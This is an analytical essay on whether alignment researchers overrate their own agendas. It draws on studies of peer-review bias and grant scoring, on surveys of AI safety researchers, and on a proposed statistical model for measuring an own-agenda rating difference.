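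In one online experiment, people worked in pairs and then reported how much each had contributed. Men and women who were paid to be accurate still overestimated their own contributions, by about the same amount. When exaggeration paid better, men exaggerated more than women. Overclaiming in a grant application could therefore combine a sincere mistake with some deliberate inflation. *Who's Really Doing the Work*, an article on overclaiming in teams, reports that collaborators don't believe overclaimers did as much as they say. A funder who didn't see the work being done has less information for judging such claims.

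The same arithmetic applies to research agendas. Suppose five agendas have made equal progress, and a researcher remembers every advance in her own but only two-thirds of the advances in each of the others. Her agenda will account for 3 of every 11 advances she remembers, so she will credit it with 27% of the field's progress, when the right figure is 20%. Uneven memory could therefore lead alignment researchers to overrate progress in their own agendas even without loyalty, ambition or prior enthusiasm.

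As before, this works only if the researcher counts successes rather than the share of projects that succeed. The studies of credit also measure who people think did the work, not whose work they think was better. A researcher could claim too large a share of the field's advances and still think another agenda was more likely to solve the problem.

### How scientists read claims from their own field

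Scientists can also be harder on their own field than on others. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of broad claim that appears in abstracts and doesn't say how many people it applies to, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants read nine conclusions from psychology and nine from biomedicine, some worded broadly and others more cautiously. On five-point scales, they rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and its impact, defined as how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it in their own thinking.

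Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers found the broad claims less credible and thought they applied less widely. Experts in other subjects didn't differ clearly from laypeople, but there were few of them. Knowing a field seems to have made people more cautious about its claims.

Peters and colleagues then compared how the two groups of specialists rated broad claims from each field.

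| Raters | Breadth, psychology claims | Breadth, biomedical claims | Impact, psychology claims | Impact, biomedical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 3.01 | 3.34 | 2.65 | 2.83 |
| Biomedical researchers | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.39 | 3.10 |

Psychologists rated their own field's claims lower than biomedical claims on both measures, and also found them less credible. Biomedical researchers didn't mark down their own field. Looking at either group alone would be misleading, because both gave biomedicine the higher ratings. The formula for the own-agenda difference allows for this, and works just as well for fields:

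breadth: ½ × [(3.01 − 3.34) − (2.83 − 3.02)] = −0.07
impact: ½ × [(2.65 − 2.83) − (2.39 − 3.10)] = +0.27

The figure for breadth is close to zero, and both it and the difference between the groups on credibility could be due to chance. The figure for impact is too large to be due to chance. So after allowing for the general preference for biomedicine, the specialists didn't believe their own field's claims more than outsiders did, but they were more inclined to use them. That may be sensible, since a psychologist has more use for a finding in psychology. If a survey asked alignment researchers how "promising" or "valuable" each agenda was, their answers could reflect the same kind of interest, and readers could mistake it for a forecast.

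Peters and colleagues suggest that psychologists were hard on psychology because so many of its well-known findings had failed to replicate. If so, researchers may be more modest about their field when it has publicly confronted its failures. But the participants read single sentences about other people's results, which is closer to reviewing someone else's proposal than to judging one's own project.

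Scientists may also doubt their own results more than their papers suggest. Bayesian Spectacles' *Strong Public Claims May Not Reflect Researchers' Private Convictions* argues that authors who publish strong claims may be well aware of the uncertainty but have little opportunity to express it. It proposes that journals print authors' own estimates of how plausible each claim is. An alignment paper that announces a major advance is therefore weak evidence of how confident its authors privately are.

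## Whether reviewers are kinder or harsher to work close to their own

Reviewers of grants and journal articles judge other people's work, some of it close to their own. Their scores can therefore show whether specialists favour their own area, which authors' opinions of their own papers can't. Two studies found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals on subjects they knew well, but two others found that reviewers favoured applicants they had cited or authors close to them in collaboration networks. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each study defined closeness.

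### Lower scores for familiar subjects

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas about diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short, single-author proposals. 142 of the school's researchers each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. The proposals were assigned at random, so specialists didn't get better or worse ones than everyone else. The evaluators worked alone, and evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

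The team measured intellectual distance, which is how far a proposal lies from the evaluator's own expertise. A librarian tagged every proposal with the standard keywords used to index medical papers, and the team compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's publications. The distance was smaller when more of the keywords overlapped.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores rose steadily with distance, and the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones.

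That figure compares different people's scores for the same proposal, but some people score everything generously. When Boudreau and colleagues also adjusted for this, the gap was 0.86 points. The formula for the own-agenda difference likewise corrects for both the proposal and the reviewer's generosity. Suppose two specialists score two proposals, one in each specialist's area, and each proposal is as close as possible to one specialist's work and as far as possible from the other's. On these results, the formula would give about −0.86, so each specialist would mark down the proposal in her own area.

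Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more faults. A proposal's merits are often obvious, but it takes expertise to spot a method that won't work. Suppose a proposal has three merits and three faults, and evaluators start at 5, add a point for each merit they see and subtract one for each fault. An outsider who sees all three merits but only one fault gives it 7. A specialist who sees all three merits and two faults gives it 6. Someone who saw everything would give it 5, so in this example the specialist is harsher than the outsider but still too kind. The experiment can't show whether the real specialists were too kind or too harsh, because it had no independent measure of how good the proposals were.

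Boudreau and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that specialists are harsh out of self-interest because close proposals may compete with their own work for money and attention. They found no sign that specialists were especially hard on close proposals with very original ideas, which should be the most threatening. Harshness changed gradually with closeness, whereas it should jump when a proposal comes very close to the evaluator's own work if self-interest were the cause. Junior and senior evaluators also behaved alike, although harshness from self-interest might depend on career stage.

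The result for original proposals is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an extra effect about as large as the main one. The gradual change in scores is better evidence, because even among evaluators who worked far from a proposal's subject, and so had little to fear from it, those somewhat closer tended to give lower scores.

Specialists were also harsher in a study where they knew whose work they were judging. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 applications to a biomedical funding programme. Reviewers rated their own expertise on each subject. The most expert reviewers gave scores 0.84 points worse than the least expert, on a scale from 1 to 5.

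The effect was smaller for senior reviewers and for senior applicants. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may forgive some faults when they already know an applicant's record, and senior reviewers probably know more applicants.

This study is weaker evidence than the medical school experiment. The organisers picked reviewers for their expertise, so the study included few real outsiders, and most reviewers judged only one application. Strict reviewers who think highly of their own expertise would produce the same pattern, and a single score can't show whether a reviewer is harsh only on her own subject or on everything. In the experiment, each evaluator scored 15 proposals, so the team could distinguish the two.

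### Favouritism and knowledge at the National Institutes of Health

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, seem to favour work in their own area. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li concluded that they were both more biased about projects in their own area and better informed about them.

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft, explains how she separated the two. If reviewers are biased towards their area, applications from it will have a better chance of funding whatever their quality. If reviewers know more about their area, quality will make more difference to an application's chance there than elsewhere. In simplified form,

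chance of funding = base + b × related + (s + k × related) × quality,

where "related" is 1 if the application is in an influential reviewer's area and 0 if it isn't. Bias appears in b, which raises or lowers the chance of every related application by the same amount. Expertise appears in k, which widens the gap between good applications and bad ones.

Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, because the NIH expects strong preliminary results, and they often publish it even if they don't get the grant. So she looked for papers each applicant published on the application's topic around the time of the review, and counted how often other researchers later cited them.

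Li treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse favouritism with merit. She therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who had more influence than temporary ones. Permanent and temporary members had similar records as scientists, and many people served in both roles at different times, so an applicant cited by a permanent member was probably no better than one cited by a temporary member.

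Li's draft covers 93,558 applications. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised her chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. When Li also took quality into account, she attributed 0.5 points to bias. The reviewers' knowledge mattered too, since a hundred extra citations raised an applicant's chance by 0.67 points if no permanent member had cited her and by 1.09 points if one had. The 0.7-point increase is a relative increase of 3.1%. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that the published estimate is 2.2%.

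If the NIH removed insiders from its committees, it would lose their knowledge along with their bias. Li estimated that if the committees had treated applicants whose work was related to that of permanent members like everyone else, about 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports a loss of about 3%, based on the published version of Li's study.

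This is a small net benefit, and Li writes in the published abstract only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Li also measures the quality of research by citations, and a committee of insiders could be better at picking work that their own subfield will cite than work that will help patients.

### Co-authors and schools of thought

Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that shared scientific views matter more than friendship in explaining why reviewers favour close colleagues. They studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. Reviewers who had written a paper with one of a manuscript's authors were one step away in the network of co-authors, those who only shared a co-author with one of them were two steps away, and everyone else was at least three. The team scored each recommendation as 1 for rejection,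 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision or 4 for acceptance.

Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer to its authors added about 0.11 points to the score. In the team's model, co-authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers.

Teplitskiy and colleagues have two main reasons to doubt that reviewers were just helping their friends. First, *PLOS ONE* asks reviewers whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is important, and has room for every paper that passes, so a favour is worth less there than at a journal with limited space. Second, reviewers two steps away were also kinder than those further off, although neither group had an obvious reason to help the authors.

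Teplitskiy and colleagues' explanation is that collaborators tend to belong to the same school of thought, meaning they share views on disputed questions and assumptions about how to study them. For example, some neuroscientists concentrate on individual nerve cells, while others think this misses what happens when many cells interact. Each side could honestly find fault with the other's methods. Teplitskiy and colleagues also cite a historical study of continental drift. Geologists knew about the evidence for it, but how far they trusted it depended on which part of the world they worked on.

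The reviews fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the team didn't measure anyone's scientific views. Co-authors scored manuscripts 0.14 points higher than reviewers two steps away, who scored them 0.09 points higher than everyone else. Friendship could therefore explain part of why co-authors gave higher scores. Authors had also nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their work, presumably choosing people they expected to like it. The study had no separate measure of the manuscripts' validity either, so close reviewers may have been too lenient or distant ones too strict.

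If alignment agendas are schools of thought, a researcher may favour papers from her own agenda even when she has never met the authors. An interpretability researcher might assume that a model's internals contain concepts people can recognise, and so be convinced by a paper that relies on this. A debate researcher who doubts the assumption would think less of the same paper, even if neither of them had overlooked any results.

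### What each study counted as close

| Study | What made work close | Did reviewers know the names? | What the study measured | Treatment of close work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared subject keywords | No | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's rating of her own expertise | Yes | Individual scores | Harsher |
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Committee decisions | Kinder |
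| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Links through joint papers | Yes | Individual recommendations | Kinder |

Hiding the names can't explain the whole difference, because Gallo's reviewers knew the names and were still harsher on work in subjects they knew well. It probably matters more that a reviewer can know a subject without approving of how somebody studies it. Two specialists on the same hormone may have matching keywords and still think each other's methods are worthless. But scientists often cite work because they find it useful, and they tend to collaborate with people whose methods they accept, so citations and joint papers pick out work that a reviewer was already likely to approve of. Similarly, people who join an agenda because they think well of it were already more likely than outsiders to approve of its work.

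A specialist can also give applications in her own subject lower scores on average than an outsider does, yet bring the subject more funding. Suppose a committee receives ten applications on one subject and funds every application that scores at least 8 out of 10. An outsider who can't tell them apart gives each of them 6. A specialist gives two of them 9 and the other eight 4, for an average of 5. The committee would fund two applications based on the specialist's scores and none based on the outsider's.

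This can't fully explain the NIH results, because Li still found some favouritism after allowing for quality. It also requires specialists to spread their scores more widely, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gallo and colleagues found more spread among the more expert reviewers, but Boudreau and colleagues found no difference. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Reviewers with subject expertise disagreed with each other slightly more than general panel members did, though the researchers had expected them to agree more.

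### When specialists give high scores

A specialist can be harsh on average and still overrate the proposals she likes best. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) found signs of this by comparing individual reviewers' scores with what the research later produced. They used 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and measured expertise by comparing the text of each proposal with the reviewer's earlier publications.

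Specialists' scores, unlike other reviewers', predicted the performance of funded projects over at least the next five years, as measured by publications, citations and wider attention. But specialists expected too much of the proposals they scored highly, though their low scores were generally accurate.

Some disappointment with top-scoring proposals is normal, since the optimizer's curse affects every reviewer who picks favourites. But specialists also made larger errors on average than other reviewers, although their scores were more informative. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may exaggerate the importance of their subject, look for evidence that confirms their views or promote their area deliberately, but they didn't test these explanations. Their results depend on a statistical correction, because only the funded projects had outcomes to compare, and the foundation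 hadn't assigned reviewers at random.

A newer trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, deals with the last problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. It can therefore test whether subject expertise itself changes the size of reviewers' prediction errors.

People often work on the agenda they think is best. An interpretability researcher's opinion of interpretability may therefore resemble a specialist reviewer's highest score more than her average score. If so, the researcher's knowledge could help her judge which interpretability projects will fail, but she could still be too hopeful about the one she has chosen.

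### From other people's proposals to one's own agenda

None of these studies asked reviewers to judge their own work. The NIH also bars an applicant's colleagues, co-authors and former advisers from discussing the application or voting on it. No such rule applies to an alignment researcher who is asked about her own agenda. She is judging her own projects, her friends' projects and her decision to spend years on them.

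Her agenda is also close to her in every sense that the studies measured. She knows the subject, works with other people in the area and probably shares their assumptions. Knowing the subject made reviewers harsher, while the other two kinds of closeness seem to have made them kinder. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the scores in its study allows a rough comparison. Moving from the most distant subject to the closest lowered scores by about a third of a standard deviation (0.86 ÷ 2.58), and moving from the most distant reviewers to co-authors raised them by about a quarter (0.23 ÷ 0.86). If both effects applied to an interpretability researcher who reviewed a collaborator's proposal, they would nearly cancel out. But the effects come from different fields and tasks, so this is not a forecast.

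A proposal is also much smaller than an agenda. The medical school asked for ideas about one group of diseases, and its specialists could find fault with every proposal in their area and still think that area deserved the most money. Li quotes an NIH reviewer who specialised in neurotoxicology and recalled thinking, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A reviewer with that attitude might still criticise the details of a neurotoxicology project. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could reject most interpretability papers she reviews and still believe that interpretability is the most promising agenda.

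Reviewers also read proposals to find faults. Researchers who find a fault in their own work may expect to fix it, as Redwood's team did, so finding more faults won't necessarily make them less hopeful.

The experiment still counts against the claim that researchers overrate their agenda because they see it in detail. The medical school's evaluators, who weren't shown names, gave lower scores to work on subjects they knew well. If alignment researchers do favour their own agenda, the studies of citations and co-authors suggest that shared assumptions and personal ties are a likelier cause than detailed knowledge. Li's results are relevant to a funder choosing reviewers for alignment grants, but they don't show how those reviewers would rank their own agenda against others.

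### Older evidence that insiders have doubts

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern of insider doubt in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who worked directly on guidance had some doubts about the published accuracy figures because they knew how much the figures depended on assumptions and judgement. People who were committed to the missiles but didn't produce the figures themselves were more confident. The greatest doubts came from people further away who distrusted the whole programme or preferred another weapon, such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

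If the trough applied to interpretability, the people who run the experiments would be less certain than the managers or funders who support them, and researchers committed to rival agendas would be the most doubtful. An agenda's most overconfident supporters might then be people who read about its successes but never see its failed experiments.

MacKenzie's curve is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. In the medical school experiment, scores kept rising with distance instead of following the curve, but the most distant evaluators had no particular reason to oppose the research. The curve also describes people's level of certainty, which doesn't determine how they rank the alternatives.

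In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began informally surveying AI researchers he met, asking how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

AI progress has since overtaken those answers, and the survey is now mainly of historical interest. AI systems converse fluently, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The experts may have described the previous 20 years correctly, but the pace has since changed. Much of the later progress came from large neural networks trained on vast datasets, which displaced specialised methods in one subfield after another. Somebody who judged a problem by the methods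 she knew best could easily have missed this.

Hanson's experts were therefore too pessimistic if they expected the old pace to continue. But he asked each expert only about their own subfield, so their answers don't show whether they thought other subfields were doing better.

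## What surveys of alignment researchers show and leave out

Hanson asked AI researchers only about their own subfields. To find out whether alignment researchers favour their own agenda, a survey would have to record what each person works on and ask everyone to rate every agenda. No published survey seems to have done both. In some, researchers rated many kinds of work, but the results don't show which kind each researcher did. In another, specialists rated only the areas they knew. Two surveys from 2026 come closer, because they let readers compare how different groups rate the same kinds of work.

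### Everyone rates everything

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed 124 people working on alignment. *Survey for alignment researchers!* invited anyone "associated with alignment" to take part and promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who did. Respondents rated how promising they found four groups of research directions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by ways of controlling or correcting a model, such as fine-tuning. They were less enthusiastic about plans to have AI solve alignment, and least enthusiastic about theory.

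Respondents also predicted how the alignment community as a whole would rate each group, and their combined predictions were close to the actual ratings. These predictions could be accurate even if researchers see little of what happens in other agendas, because a researcher can know that her colleagues admire interpretability without knowing what it has achieved.

The average of several predictions can be accurate even when the individual predictions aren't. Suppose three researchers rate interpretability 5, 3 and 1, and each predicts that everyone else agrees with them. The average prediction is 3, which matches the average rating, although two of the three predictions are off by 2 points. Respondents can't have assumed agreement on every question, because their combined predictions were wrong on some others. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level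 abilities, within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

The write-ups don't mention a question about which agenda respondents worked on, so the ranking may partly reflect who answered. Suppose two agendas both deserve a 5, but researchers add 2 points when they rate their own. If 70% of respondents work on interpretability and 30% on theory, the averages are

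interpretability: 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 6.4, and
theory: 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6.

Interpretability ranks ahead of other agendas only because more of its researchers took the survey. But more people may work on interpretability because it is better.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability did well because researchers can make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress on them in the short term. If so, this progress may impress outsiders as well as insiders, which could lead the whole field to overrate these agendas but wouldn't make insiders rate them higher than outsiders do.

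Readers also disagreed about whether the respondents were typical alignment researchers. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who had quit the survey halfway guessed that it had attracted junior people with spare time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Another commenter had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. Respondents directed 37 of the 93 donations to the camp, although only 7 people said they were involved with it.

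The mix of respondents affected at least one answer. The same commenter found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio says its main results hold when it leaves out various groups, but it could check whether the ranking depends on respondents' agendas only if it had asked what those agendas were.

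### Where the field's leaders would spend more

Technical research did much worse in a survey of people invited to a small summit on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The organisers collected answers in February 2026, and 59 people agreed to make theirs public. One question asked which of 14 subfields most needed significantly more resources, and people could choose up to three. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and US-China relations.

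The respondents may still have thought technical research was promising, since someone could consider it the most valuable subfield and believe it already gets most of the money it can use. The question also treats technical research as a single option, so it can't show how respondents would rank interpretability against debate.

The published results don't break the answers down by occupation. If more than 15% of respondents were technical researchers, some of them didn't choose their own field, which would suggest they can set loyalty aside when considering where money should go. If hardly any were, we can learn little from the result about how technical researchers judge their own work.

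The guest list was controversial too. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as what leaders in the field believe. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that an event about existential risk selects people who worry about it, and that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. Others pointed to groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

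If the critic is right, the survey may have measured the opinion of one social circle, which would be a problem for a funder who wants to know what the field thinks. It would matter less for testing whether researchers favour their own agenda, as long as the circle included people from several agendas and the survey recorded which agenda each person worked on.

Averages can also hide strong individual views. In a 2021 survey, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability between five scenarios and "other". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The medians could have been this similar even if each researcher had favoured the scenario they studied. The published results don't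 link respondents' answers to their work, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

### Specialists rate what they know

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge the areas they knew best. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of important papers on those sub-areas, and 53 responded. Respondents chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas within them, an average of about five each.

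Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area on five-point scales. The first, on importance, was that solving the sub-area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each sub-area a score out of 25. The table shows two of the highest-scoring sub-areas and two related to scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows.

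| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Training a model to match several copies of itself working together | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |

The specialists who rated the last two areas thought them important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. They may have thought the work needed more money or time, so a low tractability rating doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of an agenda's long-term prospects.

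The exact order of the sub-areas means little because so few people rated each one. Only three rated the importance of the top sub-area. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of three has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point gap in importance between the first- and fifth-ranked sub-areas.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal to funders that there is work worth funding. But the survey steered people towards their own areas, so the result may show only that nearly every specialist can find something in their own area that deserves money.

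O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's anonymity "prevents confirming if experts were biased toward their own research areas", but an anonymous survey can still include a question about each person's main area. A more serious obstacle is that the survey encouraged people to skip areas they didn't know well, so it has few outside ratings to compare with the specialists' own.

They hoped that having everybody rate their own areas would at least spread any bias evenly. If it did, the scores would all be too high, but the areas would still be ranked correctly. The ranking could be badly wrong if specialists in some areas favour their own work much more than specialists in others do.

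### When groups rate each other's kind of work

The clearest sign that researchers favour their own area comes from a 2026 poll by CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. CaML asked a panel of 14 named researchers, and then the public through the Effective Altruism Forum, to rate a series of statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

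One statement was that extra work on s-risks from AI would be more important than extra work on existential risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, possibly among animals or AI systems as well as people. The panel tended to agree, with an average of +1.2, while the public's average was −1.2. A commenter estimated that about half the panel worked mainly on animal welfare, the possible sentience of AI, or suffering more generally. CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards s-risks, but thought it useful to include people who had thought deeply about them.

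The panel was also badly split on this statement, as one would expect if half of its members were specialists. If the other half averaged −1.2, like the public, the specialists must have averaged +3.6 to bring the panel's average to +1.2. The gap between specialists and the public could therefore be much larger than the 2.4 points between the panel and the public.

The panel gave s-risk work a higher priority than the public did, but both groups disagreed that s-risk research was making good progress and was on track (only 3 of the 73 members of the public who answered agreed). Peters and colleagues found something similar among psychologists and biomedical researchers, who were more inclined to use findings from their own field but not more inclined to believe those findings applied widely.

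People who already care about extreme suffering are more likely to work on s-risks, so the poll can't show that doing this work raised their opinion of it. The poll also asked about importance rather than the chance of success. Some people found the statements hard to interpret. One of them, a commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, said he would need much more precise wording before he could give a probability.

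Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether researchers overrate progress in their own agenda. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recorded each person's main area, and asked everyone to rate the same methods. The sample included 32 technical researchers and 26 sociotechnical researchers, who study how AI affects people and society. The others worked on governance or on philosophical questions about values.

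Respondents read about four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills through relying on AI. For each risk, they rated how useful they found methods that involve human participants, such as testing a safeguard with users, and methods that don't, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues estimated how much higher each group rated the methods with human participants, using a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters. The table gives these estimates.

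| Researchers | Serious, current risk | Less serious, future risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Technical | +0.42 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points weaker, whatever the risk. Sociotechnical researchers do more studies with human participants, so each group leaned towards the methods it uses more. Treating these as each group's own methods, the formula for two teams gives an own-method difference of

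½ × (0.74 − 0.42) = 0.16.

The difference is small but probably not due to chance. For serious, current risks, technical researchers also rated human methods above their own usual ones.

Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue human studies. The ratings would fit equally well if sociotechnical researchers overvalued them, because nobody knows how useful the methods are. The sample also may not be typical. Most participants were recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and those willing to answer questions about human studies may be unusually interested in them.

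Interviews with 17 of the researchers suggest that unfamiliarity explains some of the gap. Technical researchers knew less about qualitative methods, such as long interviews, and one thought the results might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Other interviewees had better-informed objections. A policy manager at a non-profit research organisation, for instance, called existing experiments on how people work with AI badly designed and poorly controlled.

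Researchers may also avoid methods that they think are valuable, so what they work on is an imperfect guide to what they think is best. In every area that Bo and colleagues compared, respondents valued human studies more than their own practice would suggest. They blamed lack of time most, then lack of money. One student in a theoretical group told the interviewers that she avoided human studies because running them might make colleagues take her less seriously as a theorist.

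The survey groups researchers too broadly to compare agendas. Researchers who work on interpretability and those who work on debate would both count as technical, and both might prefer automated benchmarks to user studies while disagreeing completely about each other's work. The categories also overlap, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area.

### How to measure the own-agenda difference

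The same approach would work for agendas if everyone rated all of them on one question. Each rating would then have four parts:

rating = rater's generosity + agenda's general standing + own-agenda difference + error.

A researcher's rating of an agenda can be split into four parts. Generosity is how highly the researcher tends to rate any agenda. Standing is how highly people rate the agenda when it isn't theirs. The own-agenda difference is how much a rating shifts when people rate their own agenda, and error is everything else. Generosity could matter a good deal in alignment, because AE Studio found that people who lead alignment organisations are unusually optimistic by temperament, and a leader who rates every agenda highly isn't favouring her own.

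Suppose interpretability has a standing of 6, debate 5 and agent foundations 4, and everyone adds 2 points for their own agenda. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that there is one equally generous researcher from each agenda and no error. They would give these ratings:

| Researcher's own agenda | Interpretability | Debate | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 5 | 4 |
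| Debate | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Researchers' three ratings of their own agendas average (8 + 7 + 6) ÷ 3 = 7. Their six ratings of other agendas average (5 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 5) ÷ 6 = 5. The own-agenda difference is the gap between these averages, which is 2 points.

These two averages are enough only if each agenda has the same number of raters. If eight of ten respondents worked on interpretability and the other two agendas had one each, ratings of people's own agendas would average 7.7 and ratings of other agendas 4.65. The gap would be 3.05 points, even though each respondent still added only 2 points to their own agenda. Most respondents would work on the agenda with the highest standing, so some of its standing would look like favouritism. Fitting all four parts of the model together avoids this, because it compares insiders' and outsiders' ratings of the same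 agenda.

Now suppose the survey collects only people's ratings of their own agendas, much as O'Brien and colleagues did. If everyone adds 2 points, the agendas score 8, 7 and 6, which is the right order. But researchers in different agendas may favour their own by different amounts:

| Agenda | Standing | Own-agenda difference | Rating by its own researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 0 | 6 |
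| Debate | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The order is now reversed, so a funder who relied on these ratings would put the agenda with the lowest standing first. The funder couldn't detect the problem from the ratings, because 6, 7 and 8 could just as well be the agendas' real standings.

A survey needs at least three agendas to show whether the difference varies between them. With two, the formula gives only the average of the two differences. If debate researchers add nothing to their own agenda's rating and interpretability researchers add 4 points to theirs, the result is the same as if both added 2. With three agendas, each group rates two agendas that aren't its own. Those ratings show how generous the group is and how the agendas compare, which makes it possible to estimate a separate difference for each agenda.

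The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If AE Studio's 124 respondents had been spread evenly across its four groups of research, and errors had a standard deviation of 1 point, the survey could have estimated the average own-agenda difference to within about 0.2 points. Estimates for individual agendas would be less precise, especially for agendas with few researchers.

### Why a difference wouldn't prove a mistake

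In the example, where everyone adds 2 points to their own agenda, agent foundations researchers rate theirs 6 and outsiders rate it 4. The model doesn't show which group is right, because an agenda's standing is only the average of outsiders' opinions, and they may all have missed the same result. Insiders may know more, or they may have joined because they already thought well of the agenda.

Respondents might also interpret "promising" differently, with some taking it to mean "likely to succeed" and others "a good use of my skills." Asking how likely a particular result is by a particular date would remove much of this ambiguity.

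Finding no difference wouldn't prove that researchers judge their agendas well, either. They might overrate every agenda by the same amount. They might also favour their own but know more about its failures, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose the failures that interpretability researchers have seen should lead them to rate their agenda 2 points lower than outsiders do, but loyalty leads them to add 2 points. Their ratings would match the outsiders', and the bias wouldn't show up in the survey.

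### Whether existing data could answer the question

AE Studio published the anonymised answers to its survey in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. The answers include each respondent's ratings of the four groups of research, which is most of the data the test requires. The write-ups also describe data on respondents' experience, funding, publications and employers, but not on which kind of research they did. Without that, nobody can separate respondents' ratings of their own agendas from the other ratings.

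Respondents' employers would be a poor substitute for data on their research agendas. OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least one respondent, but both companies work on several agendas. Agendas would be easier to guess for people at small, specialised organisations, but there may be only one or two respondents from each.

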